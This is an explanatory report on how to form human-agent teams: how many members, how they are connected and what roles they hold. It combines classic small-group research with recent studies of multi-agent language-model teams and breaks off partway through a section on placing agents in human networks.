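# Forming human-agent teams: size, structure, role allocation, member composition and shared mental models

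## What is a human-agent team, and what is decided when one is formed?

A human-agent team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI agent that work interdependently towards a common goal. The literature also calls it a human-autonomy team, a human-machine team or a human-AI team. Much of the early research served military purposes. Designers and marketing departments now set up such teams with agents built on large language models. Whoever forms a team must decide how many members it has, who can communicate with whom, who does what, who the members are and what they understand in common. Psychologists have studied these choices in human teams for decades. There is much less evidence on teams that include agents, and much of the advice about them is based on the assumption that findings about people still hold.

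### Agents and teams

In this report, "agent" means only an AI system that acts with some autonomy towards a goal. Some computer scientists use the word more loosely. *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams* (Andrejczuk, Berger and colleagues, 2016) counts humans, robots, software and even animals as agents. Autonomy comes in degrees, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on AI in military teams, splits it into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on an order has little autonomy for that act, while space hardware that switches itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a good deal, even though no AI is involved.

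*Human-Agent Team Dynamics* (Iftikhar, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) sets five conditions for a human-agent team, adapted from definitions of human teams. The team must include one or more humans and one or more agents. Its members must interact socially, in person or virtually; share at least one goal; depend on one another in their workflow, goals and outcomes; and have distinct roles.

A designer reworking the screen of a railway ticket machine might set up three agents. A research agent collects passengers' complaints and the accessibility rules. A drafting agent turns that material into layouts. A review agent checks each layout against the rules and returns it with objections. The designer sets the direction and decides which layouts to keep. This is a team because every member needs what another produces. If the designer instead asked questions in three separate chat windows and pasted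 the answers together, there would be no team. The National Academies committee applies the same standard to people, saying that humans who each report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders are not a team. By that standard, some arrangements that people call agent teams would not count as teams.

The ticket-machine team has more than one agent, so it is also a human-multi-agent team. *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a team as at least one human and two or more agents pursuing shared goals. A single agent interacts only with the human, but two or more can also affect each other, and Lim and colleagues point to these interactions between agents as a source of unexpected behaviour.

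### The five dimensions

Team size is the number of members, humans and agents together. The designer's team has four: one human and three agents.

Team structure is the pattern of who can communicate with or direct whom. For example, the review agent might message the drafting agent directly, or every message might have to go through the designer.

Role allocation, which engineers call function allocation, assigns kinds of work and the right to make decisions to particular members. In the ticket-machine team, the sensitive choice is whether the review agent may reject a layout or only comment on it.

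Member composition is the mix of members and their characteristics. The designer could run all three agents on the same model with similar instructions, or give the review agent a different model and a persona, such as a wheelchair user who commutes daily. A persona is a written description of a character, occupation or skill set.

The last dimension is the shared mental model, which means that the members understand the task and one another in compatible ways, so each can anticipate what the others will do. The team lacks a shared mental model if the drafting agent's instructions define a rough sketch as finished work while the designer expects something a programmer could build from.

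Lim and colleagues chose these five for CrafTeam, a web tool in which professional designers assembled such teams. They drew on two reviews, neither of which contains this exact list. One is by Iftikhar and colleagues. The other is a survey by Dahiya, Aroyo, Dautenhahn and Smith of robot systems with several humans or several robots, which the University of Waterloo's *Exploring the World of Multi-Agent Human-Robot Systems* summarises. The survey's five attributes are team size, team composition, interaction model, communication modalities and robot control, and only the first two carry over directly.

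Lim and colleagues kept the dimensions that a user without programming skills could set in an interface and left out those that are hard to turn into a setting, such as interaction style and protocols for intervening in a team. The list is therefore a practical selection, and a dimension missing from it may matter as much as any on it. For instance, none of the five dimensions covers the timing of an agent's messages, which Iftikhar and colleagues report affects both the team's performance and how its human members behave.

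According to Andrejczuk and colleagues, computer scientists mostly use "team formation" to mean choosing who joins the team, while organisational psychologists use it for the later process in which members learn to work together and sort out their roles. Lim and colleagues use the term for both choosing members and organising their work, so a paper on "team formation" from either older tradition may cover only part of this broader meaning.

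### How the dimensions hang together

To sort the research, Iftikhar and colleagues borrowed a framework that Mathieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *Embracing Complexity*, use for human work teams. Older models ran in a straight line. Inputs, such as members' skills and the design of the task, fed into processes, meaning what members do with one another, and the processes produced outcomes. Researchers later replaced "processes" with "mediating mechanisms", because much of what lies between input and outcome is not behaviour at all. Trust is an example. (A mediator is a variable on the causal path between a choice and an outcome.)

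Mathieu and colleagues also reject a linear model. They draw structure, composition and mediating mechanisms as three overlapping circles that evolve together, all influenced by the surrounding organisation. Some variables belong to two circles. Team empowerment, for example, is structural because an organisation gives the team authority, and a mediator because members have to perceive that they have it.

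A study of professional hockey teams by Stuart (2017), which they describe, illustrates how the circles interact. When injury removed a team's central player, the change in membership called for a change in how the remaining players connected. Those players instead kept their old patterns of interaction or even interacted less, although trying new patterns was associated with better results.

In the version for human-agent teams, structure and function allocation are in the structural circle, members' attributes are in the compositional circle, and team size is where the two overlap. Shared mental models are where composition overlaps with the mediating mechanisms. The framework and the CrafTeam list differ on these models. In the framework, a shared mental model develops partly through working together, so nobody can simply select it, whereas CrafTeam's users typed theirs in before the work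 began.

Iftikhar and colleagues' review also shows how uneven the research base is. They narrowed 710 search results to 101 articles from 2004 to 2021, 68 empirical and 33 conceptual. More than half of the empirical work is set in the military and defence. Only seven studies dealt with composition, compared with 20 on structural factors and 36 on mediating mechanisms. The reviewers also counted 28 different ways of measuring performance, which makes results hard to compare. All the articles predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. The agents in these studies were mostly far worse at language than current ones, so findings that depend on an agent's poor communication deserve particular suspicion.

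### Process loss

Why should any of these choices affect what a team achieves? The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the standard answer in 1972, in an equation that Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don’t Work*, recalls from Steiner's course on group dynamics:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

A team's potential productivity is what its members' resources would in theory allow it to produce. Process losses are the part of that output lost to poor coordination or weak motivation. If the ticket-machine team could produce twelve usable layouts in an afternoon but produces eight, its process loss is four layouts. The drafting agent may have worked from an outdated version of the rules for an hour, or finished layouts may have waited for the designer.

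The choices made in forming a team can change either the potential or the losses in the equation. Adding members or choosing more capable ones raises the potential. The links between members, their roles and their shared understanding mostly determine how much of it the team loses. A single choice can affect both. For example, if a fourth agent adds two layouts to the potential and three to the losses, the team produces one fewer layout than before.

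As a student, Hackman thought the equation should also have a term for process gains, which people achieve only by working together. He came to think that the evidence did not justify one. Experiments with human groups compare an interacting team with a "nominal group", the same number of people working alone, whose contributions the experimenter combines. The nominal groups usually perform better. Hackman hoped that teams in real organisations would do better than those in the laboratory, but he judged that about four of the 33 work groups he and his colleagues studied were effective teams. The groups ranged from prison guards to airline crews.

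That record is bleak but incomplete. *Synergetic effects in working teams* notes that systematic research on gains in human teams started much later than research on losses. Establishing a gain also requires a clear baseline of what the team could have done. Hackman thought that the few teams that work well can reach a level of synergy that no manager could program in advance, but that putting people in a team does not bring this about by itself. The nominal group is a useful and easy test for agents too. It involves running the same agents separately, combining their output and checking whether letting them talk improves the result.

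### Teammate or tool?

Not everyone accepts that an AI system can be a member of a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that calling AI a teammate raises expectations that designers cannot meet, and that users will end up, in words the National Academies report quotes, "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and humans stay in control. I think his argument about responsibility is stronger.

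*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review of human-AI collaboration, links the view of AI as a teammate to shared agency, and shared agency to doubt about who is responsible for a mistake. If the ticket machine turns out to be unusable for blind passengers, saying that the review agent passed it doesn't settle who is responsible.

The National Academies committee accepts that these arguments have merit but keeps the team metaphor because an agent can have a part in the work that depends on what its human teammates do next. A soldier's gun, helmet or map has no such part, however heavily the soldier relies on it. The need to coordinate with a technology also grows as it becomes more capable. Team members don't have to be human. People, search dogs and drones all took part in the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida. The committee also rejects the inference that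 members of a team must be equals. They can differ in ability, responsibility and authority, and the committee notes general agreement in the field that a human should be in charge.

So the two sides agree about control, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how calling an agent a "teammate" affects the people who do it. There is little evidence on this. *Out of sync* (2026) compared student teams that worked for five weeks with either a "supportive" or a "cognitive" agent. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful, yet used more teammate vocabulary when they reflected on it. The difference in vocabulary was about one standard deviation, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to more than two, and word counts are only a rough guide to what people think. The result suggests that people can talk about an agent more as a teammate even when they find it less useful,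 but it does not settle whether the label misleads anyone.

One possible benefit of giving an AI system the role of teammate is that people could oversee it during ordinary teamwork. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a system for maintenance warnings joins the staff meeting, justifies its warning and discusses the options. The staff would still have to decide whether the system may schedule the repair itself.

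One of the committee's arguments is that treating humans and AI as teammates adds the value of team interaction, which produces better performance than individuals achieve independently. This looks weak beside Hackman's evidence, because some human teams outperform independent individuals but many do not.

On the functional view, a finding from human teams should carry over to agents only as far as its cause does. Delays and misunderstandings arise wherever one member needs another's work, so results about coordination have a fair chance of holding for agents. Results that depend on pride, boredom or fear of embarrassment are much less likely to hold, except for the human members. Team effectiveness is also hard to measure when some members are agents. Mathieu and colleagues count effects on members, such as satisfaction and learning, as part of effectiveness, and researchers usually measure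 these by questionnaire. Agents will fill in the same questionnaire, but their answers can be hard to interpret. In examples from *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), a study of agents-only teams with models available by October 2025, all three agents in a flat team rated their team's performance 5, and all four in a hierarchical team rated theirs 4 out of 5. Such uniform scores may reflect how a model answers questionnaires more than they reflect the team.

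### Recruiting people and creating agents

A manager who forms a human team picks from a limited pool of candidates whose abilities and personalities are largely fixed, and every reshuffle causes social and organisational disruption. Lim and colleagues observe that an agent, by contrast, can be made to order. A designer can write a review agent in a few minutes, then copy it, rewrite its persona and delete it the same day without harming anyone's career.

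People learn on the job, and organisational psychologists assume that human capabilities change over time. Andrejczuk and colleagues found in 2016 that computer scientists, by contrast, typically modelled software agents' capabilities as fixed. Newer agents can store memories of earlier work, as CrafTeam's did, but CrafTeam's users still found it more practical to improve a team by replacing a weak agent than by developing it.

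Because agents are easy to replace, the designer can also try many more teams than a manager of people could, but has to judge each one. The designer has no more time for this than before, and someone still has to look at all the layouts that ten copies of the drafting agent produce. Lim and colleagues saw no reliable link between adding or reshuffling agents and better performance, although they relied on users' impressions and did not measure the quality of the ideas.

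## How many members should the team have?

Each new member adds capacity to a team, but the others may also have to brief, wait for or correct that member. In Steiner's terms, a team is too large once another member would add more to its process losses than to its potential. Because agents are so cheap to copy, it is easy to add too many.

The usual way to gauge the coordination burden is to count the pairs of members who might have to deal with each other. In a team of n, each member can pair up with n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1). That counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of pairs is

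n(n − 1)/2

The number of pairs in a team grows faster than the number of members. Three members form 3 × 2/2 = 3 pairs and six form 6 × 5/2 = 15, so doubling the team here multiplies the pairs by five. The software engineer Frederick Brooks made this argument famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he used it to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

For example, if each member can produce ten layouts a day and each pair of members takes up one layout's worth of the team's time, six members would produce 60 − 15 = 45 layouts, ten would produce 100 − 45 = 55, and twenty would produce only 200 − 190 = 10. Output peaks at ten or eleven members. If each pair took up two layouts' worth of time, it would peak at five or six. No single size is therefore right for all teams, because how much each member adds and how much time each pair takes up both vary with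 the task.

The formula also assumes that everyone has to deal with everyone. A team that sends all its messages through one member has only n − 1 links to maintain, at the risk of overloading that member. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that organising agents in a structured way, on the pattern of what Brooks called a surgical team, can limit the overhead as their number grows. Without such a structure the quadratic growth is real enough. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents-only teams, token cost grew with the square of the number of agents. (Tokens are the word fragments in which providers count and charge for a model's text.)

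### Experiments with people

The oldest evidence comes from the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann, who measured in the 1880s how much force people exert alone and in groups. In the figures he published in 1913, each worker in a group of two exerted 93% as much force as one working alone. This fell to 77% in a group of four and 49% in a group of eight, so eight workers together exerted less than four times the force of one. Psychologists call this decline in output per person the Ringelmann effect.

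People may produce less in a group because they coordinate poorly or because they try less hard. Latané, Williams and Harkins separated the two causes in 1979 by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. In real groups of six, each person made about 36% of the sound they made alone. When students wore blindfolds and headphones and only believed that five others were shouting with them, each made about 74%. These students had no one to coordinate with, so the drop of 26 percentage points came from reduced effort. The further drop of 38 points in real groups came from poor coordination, because voices that are out of step partly cancel each other.

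Only the coordination loss is likely to carry over to agents, since there is no good reason to expect a language model to put less effort into a task when it works in a group.

The best-known figure for an ideal team size, 4.6 members, comes from an experiment by Hackman and Vidmar published in 1970. Groups of two to seven people worked on production, discussion and problem-solving tasks, then said whether their group had been too small or too large for the task. The "too small" and "too large" answers balanced at 4.6 members. This is the size at which members had the fewest complaints, though people often quote it as the size at which teams perform best. It reflects how comfortable people are in groups, a consideration that does not apply to agents.

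Results from small groups doing short, artificial tasks are also a poor guide to how large teams perform on complex ones. In 2016, Mao, Mason, Suri and Watts studied larger teams on a more complex task, crisis mapping. Online workers, alone or in teams of up to 32, mapped events described in tweets sent during a typhoon in the Philippines, as volunteers do after real disasters. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they drifted towards easier and less productive subtasks, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams outperformed an equal number of independent workers, so their gains from collaboration outweighed the lost effort.

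That result is better than the nominal group's, a baseline that interacting groups usually fail to beat. The task probably helped because, unlike people pulling a rope, 32 people reading tweets can work on different items at the same time and see on a shared map what the others have already covered.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Human attention is often the scarce resource in a human-agent team. Robotics researchers faced this problem long before language models, and they measure it by fan-out, the number of agents or robots one person can keep doing useful work.

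Olsen and Goodrich derived it in 2003 from two times. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far. The interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs to set it going again. While one robot works for NT minutes, the person can attend to NT/IT others, so

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drafting agent works on a layout for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the designer's attention. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The designer attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 2, the second from minute 2 to minute 4, and so on, finishing with the sixth at minute 12. By then, the first agent has worked for 10 minutes and needs attention again.

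Interaction time is hard to observe because people spend much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood measured it indirectly in 2004 by giving people more simulated robots than they could handle and counting how many were active on average. That count is the fan-out, and interaction time can be calculated from it.

The designer's schedule works only if every agent finishes exactly on time. In practice two agents will finish together, and one of them will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising simulated drones, added the waiting time WT to the formula in 2008:

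fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the 10 and 2 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), standard queueing theory gives a wait of almost three minutes per round for each of six agents. With four agents, the wait falls to about 1.3 minutes, and the formula gives 10/(2 + 1.3) + 1, or about 4. Random variation alone therefore reduces the designer's capacity from six agents to four, even though the designer is now idle about 40% of the time.

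When Cummings and Mitchell included all waiting times in their simulation, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them, while queues caused less of it. Even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. An agent that finishes in a background window while the designer is reading something else creates the same kind of delay.

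The formula assumes the agents work independently, which suits drones on separate missions better than the ticket-machine team, where a late layout also delays the review agent. Longer unattended runs raise fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than the output. If a better agent works unattended for an hour but returns six times as many layouts, and the designer needs 12 minutes to judge them, the fan-out is still 60/12 + 1 = 6.

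The same concern drives a mathematical model by Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which asks how many people should share a task when each of them has agents. In the model, work takes less time as more people divide it, but every person also has to keep in step with the others and integrate what the others' agents produce. The time to finish with n people is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn

Here E is the size of the task, c the human effort per unit of it, β the cost of keeping people's intentions consistent, τ how many times more output a person produces with agents, and γ the cost of integrating that output. The time is shortest at

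n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

For a task of 5,000 units, Liang calculates an optimal team size of 100 people without AI, 59.8 with agents that double each person's output, 31.6 with a fivefold gain and 18.3 with a tenfold gain. Liang derived these sizes from chosen parameters and did not measure them in any team. The calculation covers only the number of people, not how many agents each should have.

The absolute team sizes mean little because they depend on the size of the task. For a task a hundredth the size, all four optima shrink tenfold, and the best team with the strongest agents has fewer than two people. It is more informative that the optimum falls as agents get stronger. Most of this drop occurs because people have less to do: the strongest agents in the model cut the human effort per unit, c, to a tenth, which alone would reduce the optimum from 100 to 31.6. Liang attributes the drop to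 the growing output that people must integrate, but that accounts only for the further reduction to 18.3.

### Small teams of agents

Few experiments vary the size of teams that mix real people and language-model agents. In one experiment with simulated humans, adding a third member lowered performance. Most of the recent evidence comes from agent-only teams.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in creativity between teams of three and teams of six, whether the members were all agents or all humans. The teams proposed solutions to six problems, including plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people who did not know the source of an idea rated its novelty and usefulness, and the two ratings were multiplied to give a creativity score. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents (a 2025 model) scored 0.280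 with three members and 0.271 with six. Human teams scored 0.155 with three and 0.142 with six.

The larger GPT-4.1 teams scored higher on novelty but lower on usefulness, so their overall score stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that coordination overhead cancelled the creative gains. That may be true, but overhead alone would not explain the rise in novelty. Someone who wants surprising starting points and will filter them anyway might still prefer six agents.

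How the agents worked together mattered far more than how many there were. GPT-4.1 teams that generated and rated ideas without discussing them scored 0.212, below the 0.253 of a single agent. Teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones scored 0.308. The difference between these two methods was about ten times the difference between teams of three and six, but it nearly disappeared for o3, a reasoning model, at its highest effort setting.

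*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher result for programming. The study gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from real open-source projects. The two agents each had to add a different feature to the same program, working on separate copies and exchanging messages. A pair succeeded only if the researchers could merge both sets of changes and the merged program passed the tests for both features. As a baseline, one agent implemented both features alone.

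Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, around 50% lower than a single agent with the same total workload. The average drop across all five models was 30%. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about what they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing.

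Khatua and colleagues call this a "curse of coordination" and say that human teams, by contrast, typically benefit from extra teammates. They did not test human teams on these tasks, and the contrast is doubtful given research comparing interacting groups with nominal groups, which pool the work of people working alone. They also chose features that overlap in the code so that the agents would need to coordinate. The result therefore applies to work that is hard to divide, and human teams would probably have trouble with work split this way too.

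Splitting up information can do as much harm as splitting up code. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares agents that each hold part of the input with a single agent that has all of it. Two agents lost 15–49% of the single agent's performance, and on the harder tasks 50 agents lost 80–100%. These figures are strong evidence for using one agent when it can hold everything it needs. They are weaker evidence for tasks too big for one agent, because the single-agent baseline is then unattainable.

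Efficiency can also fall while total output rises. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled an agents-only team from 10 to 20 members, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most of the models it tested completed more tasks overall, but the efficiency score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and that of the older o3-mini fell from 95.4% to 46.8%. The better team size therefore depends on whether the team's owner needs to save time or money.

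The best team size also depends on the task. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* reports that performance first rises with the number of agents and then falls. On abstract algebra and formal logic, however, performance fell as soon as agents were added. With Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, accuracy dropped by 27.45% between one agent and eight. Performance fell less on fact retrieval, because extra agents sometimes contributed knowledge that the others lacked. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers 260 configurations, reports that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent already does well on the task.

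### Why more evidence can divide a team

A larger team can also do worse for reasons other than overhead. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from Harvard and NTT Research, found one such reason in a deliberately simple setting. Each agent sees a different small piece of a country's hidden flag. Many pieces are ambiguous, since a patch of red and white fits several countries. The agents then talk in randomly chosen pairs, one speaking and one listening, and from time to time say which country they think the flag belongs to.

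With agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the average share of correct final answers was highest at 16 agents and lower in larger groups. The maximum number of conversations grew in proportion to group size, so the larger groups did not have less time to talk per member. When small groups failed, they tended to agree on a wrong country, whereas large groups increasingly split into two lasting camps, one for the true country and one for a plausible alternative.

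Pavlova and Tanaka explain this by which agents happen to be in the group. If a fraction a of the pieces of evidence points firmly to one country, the chance that none of n agents holds such a piece is (1 − a)ⁿ. Suppose one piece in ten points firmly to the true country and one in twenty to the rival. In a group of four, there is a 66% chance that nobody holds firm evidence for the true country, so the group may settle on any answer. Among 16 agents, that chance falls to 19%, but the chance that nobody holds firm evidence for the rival is still 44%. Among 64, both kinds of evidence are almost certainly present, and neither side can persuade the other.

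This does not quite explain the drop in accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, if undecided agents copy either view with equal ease, the average share of correct beliefs keeps rising with group size. It peaks at a middle size only if undecided agents adopt one view more easily than the other. The researchers chose some of the model's parameters to match the observed trends, so the model's fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks.

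They also warn against drawing conclusions about deployed agents from a toy model. A split may be less harmful than it sounds, because a divided group still contains the right answer and so could correct itself, unlike a group that has agreed on a false belief. A human reading the messages could also see that there is a dispute to settle.

Pavlova and Tanaka gave one-eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag. This raised average accuracy by 40% in groups of eight but by only about 17% in groups of 128. The agents had no human supervisor, but if the pattern holds more widely, a supervisor who corrects a fixed share of a team's members will achieve less as the team grows.

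### When large teams pay off

Small teams of agents often do worse than one agent, but in September 2026 a team of about 10,000 solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran on an unreleased model and took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Nearly 100 agents had earlier needed about 50 hours for a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

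Ten thousand members form almost 50 million pairs. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about 270 per agent or one for every 18 pairs. That is far too few for every pair to stay in touch, even if many messages had several readers. OpenAI's staff assigned groups of agents to different versions of the problem, some aiming for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later the staff used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to other groups.

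A search like this suits a large team because only one attempt has to succeed. Steiner called such tasks disjunctive, meaning that the group does as well as its best member, provided the group recognises the right answer. Each new attempt improves the odds if it differs from the earlier ones, but agents running on the same model often repeat one another. This is probably why the staff worked to keep the groups apart and then shared selected results between them.

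Mathematics has an unusual advantage in recognising the right answer, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Liang's model assumes that people must inspect agents' output in proportion to its length, but Liang names proofs and code with automatic tests as the main exceptions. When a machine checks the work, the interaction time in the fan-out formula shrinks, so one person can keep far more than six agents working.

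The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that automatic checking was not enough by itself. In this project, also announced by Anthropic in September 2026, dozens of agents under one researcher translated a known proof into Lean in 11 days. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Lean was available to check proofs throughout, but several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), they also duplicated work.

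The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements on which it depends. An agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready, take one and prove it in a separate file. To use another agent's theorem, it needed only the statement, since Lean had checked the proof. The agents could therefore build on one another's results without discussing them, which directly reduced the coordination needed between each pair. The finished work contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher also had a small role, occasionally commenting on priorities, such as by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

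*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reports a repeat with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher steering the work. One agent led and 999 helped, claiming tasks and sharing notes through an ordinary database. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The result can't be credited to the larger team because too much else had changed. The agents ran on a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first project. Martin and colleagues also ran into a limit that could not be predicted by counting pairs. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The 1,000 agents each needed a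 separate virtual machine.

Neither company published a comparison in which teams of different sizes worked on the same problem with the same model and budget. The mathematical projects show that very large teams can work, but not that 10,000 agents were better than 1,000. Budget is a serious confounder. Epoch AI notes that a multi-agent research system from Anthropic beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, by 90.2% on an internal test, but also used 3.75 times as many tokens. A single agent allowed to work longer would presumably have achieved some of that gain.

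Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a fairer test. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum for coordinating, and compared them with agents that independently searched assigned sections of code. With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the code that the independent agents were searching. Within that code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The work is easy to divide, and communication did little harm but did not clearly make the search more efficient. It did change which flaws the agents found, since the two methods had only 12 in common.

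Team size and model generation mattered more when Anthropic gave agents a task with many dependencies, building a playable fantasy game in 12 hours. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of proposed code changes accepted into the game fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this drop mostly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. The coordination penalty in CooperBench may therefore already be smaller for current models. However, the games were bad at every team size. No program can check whether a game is fun, and Anthropic concluded that the models still needed a good deal of human direction.

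The ticket-machine team has both kinds of work. Twenty research agents could each sort a batch of passengers' complaints without talking to one another, and a program can test text size and colour contrast against the accessibility rules. But the designer has to judge whether a hurried passenger will understand a layout, or test it with passengers. If this check takes the designer 2 minutes for every 10 minutes of drafting, a fifth drafting agent will spend much of its time waiting.

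## Who should be connected to whom?

A team can have at most one link for each pair of members, but whoever forms the team can leave most pairs unconnected. The links it does have make up its structure, which can be drawn as a graph where each member is a point and a line joins two members who can communicate directly. A peer link lets two members exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical link, drawn as an arrow, also lets one of them direct the other. Role allocation determines what the directing member may decide.

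### Four ways to connect five members

Suppose the ticket-machine team adds a copywriting agent to write the button labels. The team now has five members: the designer and the research, drafting, copywriting and review agents.

In a hub, the designer is linked to each of the four agents, which are not linked to one another. In a chain, the research agent passes its material to the drafting agent, which passes a layout to the copywriting agent. The work then goes to the review agent and finally to the designer. In an all-to-all network, every member can message every other. In a multi-tier hierarchy, the designer might direct the review agent and the drafting agent, while the drafting agent directs the research and copywriting agents.

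| Structure | Links | Longest path | The most damaging loss of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | 2 links | Without the designer, no agent can reach any other |
| Chain | 4 | 4 links | Without the copywriting agent, the team splits into two pairs |
| Multi-tier hierarchy | 4 | 3 links | Without the drafting agent, the research and copywriting agents can reach nobody |
| All-to-all network | 10 | 1 link | Any four members can still all reach one another |

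The longest path is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two members who are furthest apart. It matters because each step takes time and gives someone a chance to garble the message.

Connecting five members takes at least four links, and the hub, the chain and this hierarchy are the only ways to do it with four. In all three, losing any link splits the team. The all-to-all network has six more links, so it can lose some and stay connected, but its members may have to read far more messages.

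A graph without arrows doesn't show who is in charge. If the designer directed a single orchestrator, and the orchestrator directed the other three agents, the links would again form a hub, but with the orchestrator in the middle. The designer would still be in charge, but would be at the edge and talk only to the orchestrator.

### Experiments with people

The psychologist Alex Bavelas began studying these structures experimentally at MIT in the late 1940s. Harold Leavitt published the best-known experiment in 1951. Five men sat around a table with partitions between them and passed written notes through slots. Each had a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. Leavitt could connect the men in a circle, a chain, a hub or a Y by opening and closing slots. The Y has the same links as the hierarchy above.

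The hub's fastest rounds were quicker than the circle's, and the hub needed the fewest messages. The circle used the most messages and made the most errors, although its members corrected many of them. But the men in the circle enjoyed the work more than those in the hub, where the man in the middle liked his job but the four at the edges were bored.

Bavelas's measure of centrality helps explain this. A member's centrality is the sum of all the distances in the network divided by the sum of that member's own distances. The man in the middle of the hub is one link from each of the four others, so his distances sum to 4. A man at the edge is one link from the middle and two from each of the other three, so his sum to 7. The total for all five is 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, so centrality is 32/4 = 8 in the middle and 32/7, or about 4.6, at the edge. In a circle, everyone scores 5. The men with high centrality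 tended to be the satisfied ones, and their groups tended to name them as leaders.

Leavitt's puzzle was very easy once someone had all five cards' information. Marvin Shaw reviewed the later experiments in 1964 and found that the ranking depended on the task. On simple problems, centralised groups were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons. On complex problems, such as multi-step arithmetic, decentralised groups were faster in all 18. Shaw attributed this to saturation, which happens when the person in the middle can't keep up with both everyone's messages and the problem.

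The hub's advantage on simple tasks may also have come from sparing people the need to organise themselves. In 1955 Guetzkow and Simon gave groups time between rounds to discuss their procedure. All-to-all groups took longer to find an efficient procedure, but those that did, in effect by agreeing to ignore most of their links, worked about as fast as hub groups.

Experiments with larger human networks have often found that the network's shape makes no difference. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people decided how much to contribute to a shared benefit. Average contributions did not differ significantly across five structures, which ranged from separate cliques to a random network. In *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013), people in a tightly clustered network were no more likely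 than those in a random one to settle on a risky option that paid off only if others chose it too.

The difficulty in these games was getting people to risk contributing, and new links do little about that. Structure should matter more when a member needs information that someone else has. *Does communication help people coordinate?* tested such a case, in which 20 people on a network had to agree on one option but could see only their neighbours' choices. Their chances improved significantly when they could send messages to the whole network, but not when they could message only their neighbours.

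### Where to put an agent among people

The clearest experiment on position in mixed teams used very simple agents. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions of a colouring game. Each network had 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours, could change it at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. To win, the group had five minutes to reach a point where no two neighbours had the same colour.

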